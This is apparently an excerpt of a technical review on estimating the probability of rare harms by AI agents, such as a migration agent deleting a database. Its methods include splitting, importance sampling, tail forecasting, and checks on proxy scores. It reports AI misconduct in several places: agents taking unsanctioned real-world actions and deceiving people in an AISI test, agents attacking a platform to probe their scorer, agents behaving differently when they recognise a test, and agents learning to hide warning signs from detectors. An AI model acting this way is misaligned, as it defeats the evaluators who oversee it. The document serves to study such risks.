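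The estimate is unbiased because copying and dropping leave each run's expected weight unchanged. A run with weight $w$, in a group with total weight $W$ and $n$ places, gets $nw/W$ copies on average. Each copy weighs $W/n$, so together they weigh $w$ on average. The copies then continue with the original agent's probabilities. The score doesn't appear in this calculation, so the proof holds for any way of grouping the runs, even a useless one.

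The grouping does affect the variance. The paper shows that with many runs, the variance from each checkpoint is approximately $1/N$ times

$$\sum_b \frac{\pi_b^2}{\alpha_b}\,(U_b+V_b)$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the chance that an ordinary run is in group $b$ at that checkpoint, and $\alpha_b$ is the share of places given to that group. $V_b$ is the variance of the reach probability within the group, and $U_b$ is the average variance that the next stretch of the run will add. If all the runs in a group are equally dangerous, $V_b$ is zero and it doesn't matter which ones the procedure copies. If one run is about to delete the database and the others are harmless, the estimate depends heavily on whether the procedure copies that run.

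The score therefore doesn't have to equal the reach probability. It only has to put runs with similar reach probabilities in the same group.

### A test with a rate of 1.24 in 100,000

The paper tested the method on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The prompt was about a girl who finds a huge cabinet, and the rare event was a story that a classifier scored as toxic. A set of 1,048,576 plain samples put the rate at 1.24 in 100,000. Each repetition of the test then used 14,336 samples. The paper compared several ways of grouping the partial stories:

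| Grouping | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation | Repetitions with an estimate of zero | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Harm score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then harm score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Layers 3 and final, latest token, then harm score | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Layer 4, average over tokens, then harm score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

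The gain is the number of samples that plain sampling would need for the same accuracy, divided by the number that this method needs. Grouping by the harm score alone had a gain of 0.38, so it needed more samples than plain sampling. The score measures how toxic the text already is, and almost nothing is toxic early in a story, so partial stories with very different chances of turning toxic get similar scores.

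The last three groupings use the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. The procedure clusters partial stories with similar representations until the eighth checkpoint, then switches to the harm score, which is more informative by that point. The best of these groupings roughly halved the number of samples needed. The table shows only some of the combinations of layers and switching points that the paper tested, so the best grouping's lead may be partly due to selection.

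A gain of 2.16 is also modest. The standard deviation of 2.00 is still 1.6 times the true rate, so a single repetition with 14,336 samples can't measure the rate well. The reference rate comes from only about 13 toxic stories, which gives it a relative error of about 28%. So the test can't show which of the last three averages is closest to the truth.

A method can find many examples of the event and still estimate its probability inaccurately. With the harm score alone, 97.3% of the final samples were toxic, the highest share of any method in the comparison. But a partial text that looks harmless, and therefore has a large weight, can still become a toxic story. A few such stories can dominate the estimate, which probably explains the large standard deviation.

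A second test estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers, using five repetitions of 1,024 samples each. For a prompt about illegal goods, 10,000 plain samples gave a rate of 0.25%. The method averaged 0.31% with internal representations and 0.40% with the harm score alone. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the version with internal representations had a spread of 0.07 percentage points, while plain sampling with the same budget would have had about 0.16. For a prompt about disinformation, where the rate was 2.59%, the method's spread was 0.52 points and plain sampling's would have been about 0.50. The method therefore seems to help only with the rarer event, although five repetitions give only a rough measure of spread.

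The weighted samples can also be reused if the definition of the harm changes. In another of the paper's story tests, lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Versions with internal representations gave new estimates within about 2% of that rate. Two methods that had altered the model to favour the original event gave estimates about 60% too low. An evaluator who first counts any deleted volume as the harm, and later counts only unrecoverable data, could likewise recalculate from the same runs.

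### How an unbiased estimate can usually be zero

Random grouping is as unbiased as the best grouping in the table, but it returned zero in 91.2% of repetitions. The other 8.8% must average about 14 in 100,000, or 11 times the true rate, to bring the overall average to the true 1.24 in 100,000. An evaluator who runs the procedure once will probably get zero, and otherwise a figure far too high. Plain sampling with the same 14,336 samples would return zero about 84% of the time.

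An estimate above zero can also leave out a route to deletion. Suppose again that the access-token route, which needs no production connection, doubles the true probability to 10 in 10,000. In the weighted example, these deletions can occur only among the 500 runs that hadn't connected, and the chance that any of the 500 makes one is only about 22%. Each one adds about 20 in 10,000 to the estimate. The estimate is still right on average, but in 78% of repetitions the evaluator sees only the database route and gets about 5 in 10,000.

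Splitting makes the problem worse in this case. A thousand plain runs would have about a 39% chance of including a deletion by access token, but splitting lowers that chance by moving half its places to the connected runs. An evaluator can limit this effect by leaving more places with low-scoring runs, though the estimate for the known route will then be less accurate.

### Reweighting runs from an altered agent

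Importance sampling changes the agent so that the harm happens more often, then corrects for the change. If $P$ is the probability of a run under the original agent and $Q$ is its probability under the altered one, each harmful run counts as $P/Q$ instead of 1. Suppose an altered migration agent destroys data in 10% of runs, and every harmful run is 200 times as likely as under the original. Each harmful run then counts as 1/200, and 1,000 runs give an estimate with a relative error of only about 9.5%.

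Dorman and colleagues define the altered distribution by exponential tilting, which multiplies each text's original probability by $e^{-\lambda\phi}$, where $\phi$ is the graded score and $\lambda$ controls the direction and strength of the change. To sample from the tilted distribution, they cut an existing text at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that depends on the score. They then combine samples from several values of $\lambda$ into one estimate. They demonstrated the method by measuring how often an 8-million-parameter story model writes text that is very hard to read.

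Tilting by the harm indicator alone would give no more guidance than plain sampling until a run deleted the data. Even a graded score may not be enough. Yang and colleagues found that Dorman's method produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the method's small edits, which make it hard to reach events very different from the current text.

Other researchers train or adjust a model so that it produces the event more often. According to Angell and colleagues, this method matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the altered model may favour only some forms of the failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports that reweighting worked well on short pieces of code with one kind of failure, but sometimes missed the true rate by a wide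 margin on longer functions that could fail in several ways.

Long runs also make importance sampling harder because the weight is a product over every token the agent writes. If the altered agent makes each of 10,000 tokens in a run just 0.1% more likely, it makes the whole run about 22,000 times more likely. Differences that small can therefore give two similar harmful runs very different weights. Splitting only requires the ability to continue a run, but importance sampling requires the probability of every token under both agents, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide.

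### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Splitting and importance sampling estimate the risk of one task or prompt. An agent in use will receive many, and most of the danger may come from a few of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how bad the worst will be among many more requests than they can test.

Researchers first measure the probability $p$ that each test request produces the harmful behaviour, which gives a graded score even if every sampled answer is harmless. They convert it to $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, plot the ten highest values against the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed each one, and fit a straight line. They then extend the line to rarer requests. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample.

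For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in a thousand. Then $-\ln p$ halves from 13.8 to 6.9. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 3%, and the worst of 100,000 about 18%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with two Claude models and their base versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

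The forecast depends on the ten highest scores and assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as later requests. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the method usually overestimates risk, but can underestimate it if the test set misses a rare type of request with a high failure rate. For the migration agent, that might be a company with a mislabelled configuration file. If one company in 10,000 has such a file, a test on 1,000 companies will probably include none, and the ten highest scores will not reflect the problem.

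Measuring $p$ is also harder for agents. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model's token probabilities. An evaluator can't do this for a migration that can go wrong in many ways over hundreds of steps. The evaluator could instead use splitting to estimate the probability for each of several hundred companies, then extrapolate to many more. Dorman and colleagues suggest a similar combination for language models, but errors in the individual estimates would carry over into the forecast.

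### Saving and restoring an agent's environment

Copying a partial migration requires more than copying a partial text, because the program must also copy the server, including its files, running programs and open connections. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) states the general requirement that a simulator be able to resume from a saved state with fresh randomness. If the software replays stored model responses or fixes the random seed, every copy will do the same thing and the extra continuations will add no information.

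Ordinary tools are too slow or save only part of this state. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), a system for copying a live agent environment, explains that disk-based virtual machine snapshots are too slow for frequent copying, and that file copies leave out running programs. The standard Unix operation for duplicating a program copies only one of its threads, the strands of work it runs in parallel. *TimeTravelContainer* copies processes, threads, files, network state and memory together.

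Checkpointing speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *DeltaBox* (Dong, 2026) describes a system that saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds and restoring about 2. At that rate, starting the 3,000 continuations in the last three stages of the migration would add about six seconds, a tiny fraction of the agent's working time.

Anything outside the sandbox is harder to restore. In the PocketOS incident, the production volume was on the hosting company's servers, so a snapshot of the agent's machine would not have included it. If a thousand continuations share one outside database, the first deletion changes what the others find, so they are no longer independent samples. Restoring a file system also doesn't reverse payments or emails. The evaluator has to replace these services with simulated ones and save their state in the snapshot. The snapshot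 also needs the agent's conversation, which may be impossible to restore exactly if the vendor hides part of the model's reasoning.

Splitting also helps little when a harm comes without warning. If every migration has the same 0.0005 chance of a sudden deletion at its last step, all partial runs before that step are equally dangerous, so no score can separate them. The evaluator can save time by restarting just before the last step, but still needs to run that step as many times as plain sampling needs complete runs. The savings in the worked example are large because the earlier milestones show that some runs have become much more dangerous than others.

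### The closest experiments with agents

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used splitting to estimate how often a tool-using agent causes a rare harm. The weighted-ensemble tests used text alone, without tools or an outside environment.

The closest precedent for the copying is a method for improving agents. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) ran 15 copies of an agent in parallel on simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks. At chosen steps, they dropped runs with low predicted rewards and copied those with high ones, then kept the run with the highest reward at the end. With GPT-4.1-mini on the science tasks, this method scored 0.673 on average, compared with 0.616 for the best of 15 ordinary runs. It needed no access to the model's internals.

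Its predictions came from a smaller language model that the researchers had trained on the agent's earlier runs. When they used a model without this training to judge the partial runs, the results were inconsistent. With GPT-5.1 on the science tasks, for instance, that version scored 0.506, while the best of 15 ordinary runs scored 0.533. An evaluator who asks a language model how close a migration is to disaster may get a similarly unreliable score.

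Even with the trained predictor, GPT-5.1's score on the crafting tasks fell from 0.889 to 0.790, and Hwang and colleagues suspect that the procedure dropped promising runs. Predicting a rare harm would be harder still. But Uesato and colleagues' approach of learning from weaker agents has some support, because a predictor trained on a small open model's runs helped GPT-4.1-mini on all three kinds of task, though less than one trained on GPT-4.1-mini's own runs.

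In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied harm by agents by searching for unsafe runs. Their system builds a tree of the agent's possible actions and the environment's responses, and uses a judge model's scores to explore the more dangerous branches. It found unsafe behaviour that ordinary tests of the same agents had missed.

They define their safety score as the share of probability that falls on safe runs, but count only runs above a minimum likelihood. In the experiments, they report the fraction of explored runs that the judge labelled safe. Because the search favours dangerous branches, that fraction can be much lower than the agent's real chance of acting safely. The calculation also treats each tool's response as fixed once the agent calls the tool, which would leave out the chance that a network fault drops the connection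 just before the agent sends a destructive command.

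## When do graded scores come apart from the real outcome?

A graded score is useful only if it tracks the harm. It can track the harm poorly from the start, because the evaluator missed a route to the harm or because agents that get equally close behave differently at the last step. It can also stop tracking the harm once someone selects runs by their scores or trains an agent to improve them.

### Routes that nobody listed

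Suppose the migration agent also runs a clean-up script that deletes old tables from a staging server, where engineers rehearse changes. In one of every 1,000 runs, a wrong setting points the script at production, and the script destroys data that has no usable backup. The script has its own credentials, so this can happen without the agent reaching any of the four milestones. The true probability of losing the database is now about 0.0015, but the milestone success rates still multiply to 0.0005.

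The script causes two thirds of all losses, and the score does not predict them. Because 80% of runs never obtain production credentials, most of the runs in which the script destroys the database score 0, the same as runs in which nothing goes wrong.

The missing route also makes repairs look more effective than they are. If the developer halves the rate at which the agent executes a prepared command, from 50% to 25%, the milestone estimate also halves, from 5 to 2.5 in 10,000. The true risk falls by only a sixth, from 15 to 12.5 in 10,000. If the developer prevents that step altogether, the estimate falls to zero, but the agent still destroys the database once in 1,000 runs.

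In July 2026, agents in an AISI evaluation behaved harmfully outside the scored task. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet, including attempts to deceive people. A count of steps completed on the simulated network would include none of these actions. AISI's staff found out about them because general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system.

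The rate is hard to interpret. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused things that earlier ones had left online. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude the task had no permitted solution. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

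An agent can get a nearly perfect score for ordinary work while causing harm in the process. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, four agents completed 95.1% of tasks on average. In 58.2% of all attempts, the agent completed the task and also caused the harm the benchmark checks for.

An evaluator can guard against unlisted routes by checking the outcome of every run, whatever its score. A program that counts the rows in production and tries to restore the backups would detect a loss caused by the script. It would have a 63% chance of finding at least one such loss in 1,000 runs, and a 95% chance in 3,000. A single loss in a run that passed no milestones proves that the list is incomplete. If no such loss occurs in 3,000 runs, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 10 in 10,000 for the risk from other routes, twice the estimate for the listed one. The milestone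 method reduces the number of runs needed to measure the risk only for the listed route.

Another remedy is to close routes instead of listing them. AISI is adding finer controls on internet access, along with monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test. For the migration, an engineer could remove the clean-up script's permission to change production.

### Rankings that reverse

Even with a complete list of milestones, a score can rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose agent A prepares a destructive command with no usable backup in 90% of its runs, but executes it in only one in a million of those runs. Agent B gets that far in 1% of its runs and executes the command in half of them. In all other runs, neither agent passes any milestones.

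| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that pass three milestones | 90% | 1% |
| Chance of the last step from there | 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| Average milestone score | 0.675 | 0.009 |
| Probability of losing the database | 0.0000009 | 0.005 |

A's average score is 77 times B's, but B is more than 5,000 times as likely to destroy the database. An agent told to draft every command and wait for a person to approve it could easily behave like A.

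A small test would probably make A look worse. In 100 runs, A would prepare about 90 destructive commands and B about one. There is a 61% chance that neither agent would destroy anything, in which case the evaluator could compare them only by their scores.

The probability of harm is the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that a near miss turns into the harm. Ranking agents by their near misses works if the agents differ more in that rate than in that chance. Agents A and B differ by a factor of 90 in their rate of near misses and by a factor of 500,000 in the chance that a near miss turns into the harm.

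Smaller reversals occur in real tests. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents jobs that needed a resource another task was already using, such as a graphics processor or a meeting room. A judge model read each run and decided whether the agent had deliberately interfered with the other task. Separate programs checked for a takeover, in which the agent finished its own job and the other task failed. Across 30 combinations of model and agent software, agents interfered in 57.1% of runs and completed a takeover in 44.5%.

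When run in Anthropic's Claude Code, GLM-4.7 interfered more often than Qwen3.7-Flash (52.5% compared with 41.4%) but completed fewer takeovers (33.0% compared with 46.8%). In OpenCode, Qwen3.7-Flash had the higher rate on both measures, so the models' order depends on the software they run in. The types of conflict also rank differently on the two measures. Conflicts over names, such as two programs that need the same network port, led to the most interference (84.0%) but ranked third for takeovers (48.6%). Conflicts over locks and reservations ranked third for interference (52.5%) and narrowly first for takeovers (54.5%). Interference isn't strictly a milestone on the way to a takeover, because an agent can make the other task fail without meaning to.

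Runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is incorrectly on a runway, offer a comparison from outside AI. Kolomiiets (2026), in *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements*, analysed 27,079 of them at 565 US airports. The rank correlation between how often an airport had incursions and how severe they tended to be was −0.08, so airports with more incursions did not tend to have more severe ones. Severe cases are very rare (nine of the 1,679 incursions in the 2024 fiscal year), which makes each airport's severity hard to estimate. A frequency ranking is still useful. If the same share of incursions is severe at two airports and one has three times as many incursions, it will also have about three times as many severe ones.

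For agents, evaluators can measure the last step separately by starting both agents from the state with a prepared command and no backup. Twenty continuations from each agent would lead to about ten deletions by B and almost certainly none by A. Because A reaches that state 90 times as often, it is safer only if its chance of taking the last step is less than a ninetieth of B's, or about 0.56%. By the rule of three, about 540 continuations of A without a deletion would be enough to show that its rate is below this threshold. Confirming that the rate is as low as one in a million would take about three million continuations, but the comparison doesn't require it.

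### Selection favours errors

Evaluators often pick the runs with the highest danger scores, and developers often pick the version of an agent with the lowest. Both choices favour cases where the score is wrong. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law. One of them, regressional Goodhart, is related to regression to the mean and requires only that the score correlate imperfectly with the goal.

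Suppose a judge model's score for each run is the run's true closeness to the harm plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score among 1,000 runs is then about 4.6 on average, half from closeness and half from error. The run with that score therefore has an average closeness of about 2.3, compared with about 3.2 for the closest run. The top-scoring run is probably not the closest one, though it is still much closer to the harm than the average run.

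*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the same noise model to explain why optimising for the scores of a reward model (a network that scores another model's answers) improves true quality less than you would expect from the scores. If simple noise were the only source of error, true quality should still rise with the score. In the paper's experiments it eventually fell, so simple noise can't be the whole explanation.

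Optimisation can also reach unusual cases in which the correlation no longer holds, which *Embedded Agency* calls extremal Goodhart. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers:

| Answer | Probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

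The third answer is the least acceptable, but an irrelevant feature gives it the highest reward. Across the model's ordinary answers, reward and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88, which would look excellent in a validation study. Choosing the highest-reward answer out of ten raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.81. Choosing from 50 lowers it to 0.58, because the third answer then appears in 64% of batches and is chosen whenever it appears.

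Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, calculate how strongly this kind of selection depends on the very top scores. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of answers at position $u$ in the ranking by score, where 0 is the bottom and 1 is the top. The average true value of the highest-scoring answer out of $N$ is

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

As $N$ grows, the factor $Nu^{N-1}$ puts nearly all the weight close to $u=1$. With $N=64$, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores, and with $N=1{,}000$, half would come from the top 0.07%. Errors confined to such a small group would hardly change the score's average accuracy.

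Whether selecting from more answers helps depends on how common very large errors are, because an extreme score can come from an extreme true value or an extreme error. If the errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that an extreme score more likely reflects the true value, and more selection keeps helping. With a Laplace distribution, which has more large errors, the benefit levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, the benefit eventually disappears, and the top-scoring answer is no better than a random one. Selection can do worse than random choice if the errors vary most among the worst answers.

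Gui and colleagues found few failures of this kind in real data. In six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model they examined, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average, and all six were in code generation. With three of those reward models, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points less often than picking at random. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures almost as well as a statistic based on the top scores. Agents write a lot of code, so people who evaluate agents have more reason than most evaluators to worry about these failures.

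People can also over-optimise a score by changing a prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that led a system to use a judge model's preferred vocabulary. The judge then passed 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

Selection can also mislead a developer who is choosing what to release. Suppose a company tests 20 equally dangerous versions of the migration agent on 1,000 runs each. Each version prepares a destructive command with no backup once per 1,000 runs on average, so it has a 37% chance of never doing so in its test. About seven versions will have no near misses. If the company releases one of these and publishes its test result, it will report zero near misses for an agent that is no safer than the rest.

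Selecting the worst cases has the same effect in reverse. The US Federal Aviation Administration flags an airport location that has three or more runway incursions in a calendar year. Kolomiiets notes that some of these locations just had an unlucky year, so part of their later improvement is regression to the mean rather than the result of safety work.

To correct for selecting on luck, the company should run its chosen version another 1,000 times and report only those results. But if the score itself is wrong, new scores will repeat the error. The evaluator then has to check the true outcomes of the highest-scoring runs. In a search for failures, the harm indicator already provides this check.

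### Training away the warning signs

A developer who finds near misses will want to train the agent to avoid them. Suppose the migration agent connects to production in 5% of the runs where it has credentials, and training cuts this to 0.5%. Near misses and lost databases both become ten times rarer in the test. But the agent has had almost no practice working while connected to production, so its chance of losing the database once connected may still be 5%. A customer whose migration requires a production connection would then face the same risk as before the training.

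Training can also hide near misses without preventing the harm. Suppose the evaluator detects prepared commands by looking for draft files, and the developer penalises every run that contains one. The agent might learn to be more careful, or it might learn to send commands without saving a draft. In the second case, flagged runs fall from 10 in 10,000 to zero, while 5 in 10,000 runs still end in a lost database. Before the training, a test of 1,000 runs had a 63% chance of containing at least one flagged run. Afterwards, the only warning is an actual loss, and a test of the same size has a 39% chance of containing one.

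In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence, although they studied cheating on multiple-choice questions rather than near misses. They first trained models to follow hints that pointed to a wrong answer, then tried several ways to remove the habit. Their exploit rate is the share of questions on which a model answers correctly without the hint but gives the hinted wrong answer with it. For the small model Qwen3-4B, this rate started at 71.9%.

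Choosing a training method by exploit rate alone would have favored one that stopped the model from following hints without teaching it to answer the questions. That method trains the model away from its cheating answers. It had the lowest exploit rate, 0.6%, but the model answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly. Fine-tuning on good examples left a higher exploit rate, 3.9%, but the model got 45.6% of those questions right.

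He et al. also found that fine-tuning on good examples often suppresses a behaviour only superficially, so further training brings it back. They cite earlier work showing that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a response. A model may therefore learn to avoid starting a bad course of action without learning how to stop once it has started.

Their remedy is to also train from the middle of bad responses. They save examples of the model cheating, cut each one off at a random point, let the model continue from there and reward it for recovering. This reduced the exploit rate to 1.6% for Qwen3-4B and 2.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, and in most settings the behaviour was less likely to return. But when the researchers retrained Qwen3-4B on a large amount of cheating data, the version fine-tuned on good examples held up better.

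The equivalent for the migration agent is to start some training runs with a production connection open or a destructive command already prepared, and reward the agent for stopping. The developer should also keep at least one measure out of training, such as how often the agent takes the last step when started from a saved state, and use it to check for problems.

### A drug that improved the surrogate

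In a well-known medical example, a treatment removed a warning sign but made the outcome worse. Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and some drugs suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives. It compared the drugs with a placebo only in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the treatment was known to work on the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats.

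Extra heartbeats predicted death in untreated patients, but suppressing them with encainide or flecainide did not remove the danger, and the drugs added a new one. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). Two thirds of the deaths came from arrhythmia, which doctors had hoped to prevent. Similarly, near misses can predict an agent's harms well until a developer trains against them.

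CAST's investigators discovered this because they counted deaths, and a developer who trains an agent against a graded score likewise has to keep counting the harm itself. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, criticises doctors for extending the trial's result to patients with other heart conditions without direct evidence. Similarly, a score that fails for one agent after one kind of training may still work for another.

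### Agents that respond to the scoring

An agent may also change its behaviour because of how it thinks the evaluator will score it. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, they seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

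The effect on a graded score could be large. If the migration agent recognises a test in nine runs out of ten and stays away from production whenever it does, the test will show only a tenth of the real rate at which it approaches production. More runs won't correct this, because they will all have the same bias. Evaluators also can't always tell what an agent believed. AISI has not yet established how far the agents in its incident thought they were in a fictional scenario.

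Evaluators can make the scoring harder for an agent to influence. Xie and colleagues keep their grading scripts outside the agent's workspace and confirm that the agent can't reach them, though an agent could still guess which actions count toward the score. An agent has less influence over a harm indicator computed from the database's state than over a judge model that relies partly on the agent's account of its work.

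### The damage depends on the use

In a search, a bad score wastes runs and can steer the evaluator away from the most common failure. With the clean-up script included, random search takes 667 runs on average to find a lost database, and two thirds of the losses it finds come from the script. A search guided by the milestones would concentrate on runs that connect to production and might never try a different staging configuration.

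In splitting, a bad score leaves the estimate unbiased but can make its variance higher than plain sampling's. In the earlier weighted example with 1,000 runs, the relative error was about 37%, compared with 141% for plain sampling. If the clean-up script runs late in the migration, losses become three times as common, so plain sampling's error falls to 82%. The weighted method's error rises to about 94%, because nearly all the losses caused by the script occur among the runs that hadn't connected, which carry much larger weights.

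A bad score puts a false risk figure in a report, and collecting more data makes that figure look more precise without correcting it. Raising the number of runs at each milestone from 250 to 25,000 would cut the relative sampling error of the milestone estimate from 36% to 3.6%, but the estimate would still be a third of the true risk.

Road-safety researchers also struggle to estimate risk from near misses. They often measure time to collision, the seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that many encounters with a value below 1.5 seconds end safely, and concludes that such measures are reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk. Even the ranking is doubtful for AI agents that differ as much at the last step as A and B do.

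To estimate crash probability from near misses, researchers usually fit a curve to the most extreme ones and extend it to the point of collision, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes. *Simulating the Unseen* objects that this depends on strong, hard-to-verify assumptions about the curve's shape. For a deleted database, it may not even be clear what quantity to extend.

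A score may also add no information beyond the outcome. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) tested whether judge models' scores for how an agent worked could predict a later consequence that neither the judges nor the agent had seen. Scores from four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters added no detectable predictive value beyond the agent's success and cost, but scores from a 32-billion-parameter judge of the same runs did. Readers of a risk report therefore need to know which judge produced its scores.

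## How can a score be tested and corrected before anyone relies on it?

The easiest test of a graded score is whether its harm threshold, the value that is supposed to mean the harm has happened, agrees with the harm indicator. An engineer can check this without waiting for a catastrophe. In a copy of the migration environment, the engineer deletes the production tables by hand with no backup, which should raise the score to its maximum and set the indicator to 1. The engineer can then repeat the deletion through the hosting company's API and from inside a script. With a working backup in place, the score should stay below the threshold and the indicator should stay at 0.

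A loose threshold can badly distort an estimate. *SCARCE* compares its own method with a standard form of subset simulation on a small problem, estimating how often slight changes to images of handwritten digits make a neural network misread them. Plain sampling with a million changes per image put the average rate at 0.40%, but standard subset simulation gave 0.96%. The paper attributes the difference to a threshold that counted too many results as failures.

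The next test is whether harm becomes more frequent as the score rises. The evaluator saves runs at several scores, lets the agent continue from each, and counts the continuations that end in harm. With 200 continuations per milestone, the migration agent would destroy data in about 100 from a prepared command, about 10 from only a connection, and usually one or none from credentials alone. Distinguishing credentials alone from the start of a run would take about 5,000 continuations from each, which would produce on average 12.5 losses from credentials and 2.5 from the start.

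Continuing runs from saved states can quickly expose a badly built score. If milestones count in any order, an agent that has executed a destructive command on a test server scores 0.50, the same as one that has connected to production. With 200 continuations from each state, about ten from the production connection would end in a lost database, and probably none from the test server. The saved states should come from many runs, because 200 continuations of one run show only how dangerous that run was.

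The order also has to hold for other agents and tasks. The second migration agent executes a prepared command only 1% of the time, but its danger still rises with each milestone, so the evaluator can reuse the order. The probabilities have to be measured again because they are 50 times lower. *SCARCE* includes a score that failed on a new task. The score measured how close an input's internal representation was to those of known failures. It was among the five best scores for the digit images, but on harmful answers from a language model its average error was 57%, and raising the number of samples from 20,000 to 500,000 did not fix it.

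Finally, auditors have to look for harm among the low-scoring runs. A program can check every run for a deleted database, but a person may have to read a run to discover that an agent revealed confidential information in a long report. Auditors can read only a sample of the runs, and they should draw it at random, because if they pick suspicious-looking runs they will mostly find the kinds of harm they already had in mind.

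### Calibrating on a milder harm

Most of these tests require observed cases of harm. An evaluator who has never seen the migration agent cause an unrecoverable loss may have seen it delete tables that a backup could restore. If the agent does this in 2% of runs, 1,000 runs will contain about 20 such cases, enough for a rough check of whether the score predicts them. The evaluator might then assume that the score predicts unrecoverable losses equally well.

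That assumption can fail because the two events may have different causes. Suppose the agent usually looks for a backup before it drops a table, and most recoverable deletions happen because it finds one and goes ahead. A score calibrated on those deletions would indicate more danger when the agent has just confirmed a working backup, even though that check prevents an unrecoverable loss.

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a study of hard braking on roads, cites two conditions from earlier research on near-crashes for using a milder event as a proxy for a serious one. The two events should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Researchers in workplace and road safety have tested both conditions on far more data than anyone has for AI agents.

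### The accident triangle

In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor ones and 300 near misses. Safety managers drew this ratio as a triangle, and many took it to mean that preventing small incidents would also prevent deaths. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) describes two main objections. Heinrich's original data are not available, so nobody can verify the ratio. Severe accidents may also have different causes from minor ones.

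Yorio and Moore tested the safety triangle on data from 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012 by checking whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. When each type of incident was considered alone, each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death the next year by 6.63, and each additional near miss multiplied them by 1.08. But mines where people work more hours tend to have more incidents of every kind. After they controlled for hours worked and the other types of incident, the factors fell to 1.37 and 1.02, and injuries of intermediate severity had no detectable effect. Whether the results formed a triangle also depended on how Yorio and Moore grouped injuries by severity.

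An evaluator who compares agents needs to make the same kind of adjustment. An agent that performs ten times as many migrations will have more near misses and more lost databases, even if near misses are unrelated to how dangerous a single migration is.

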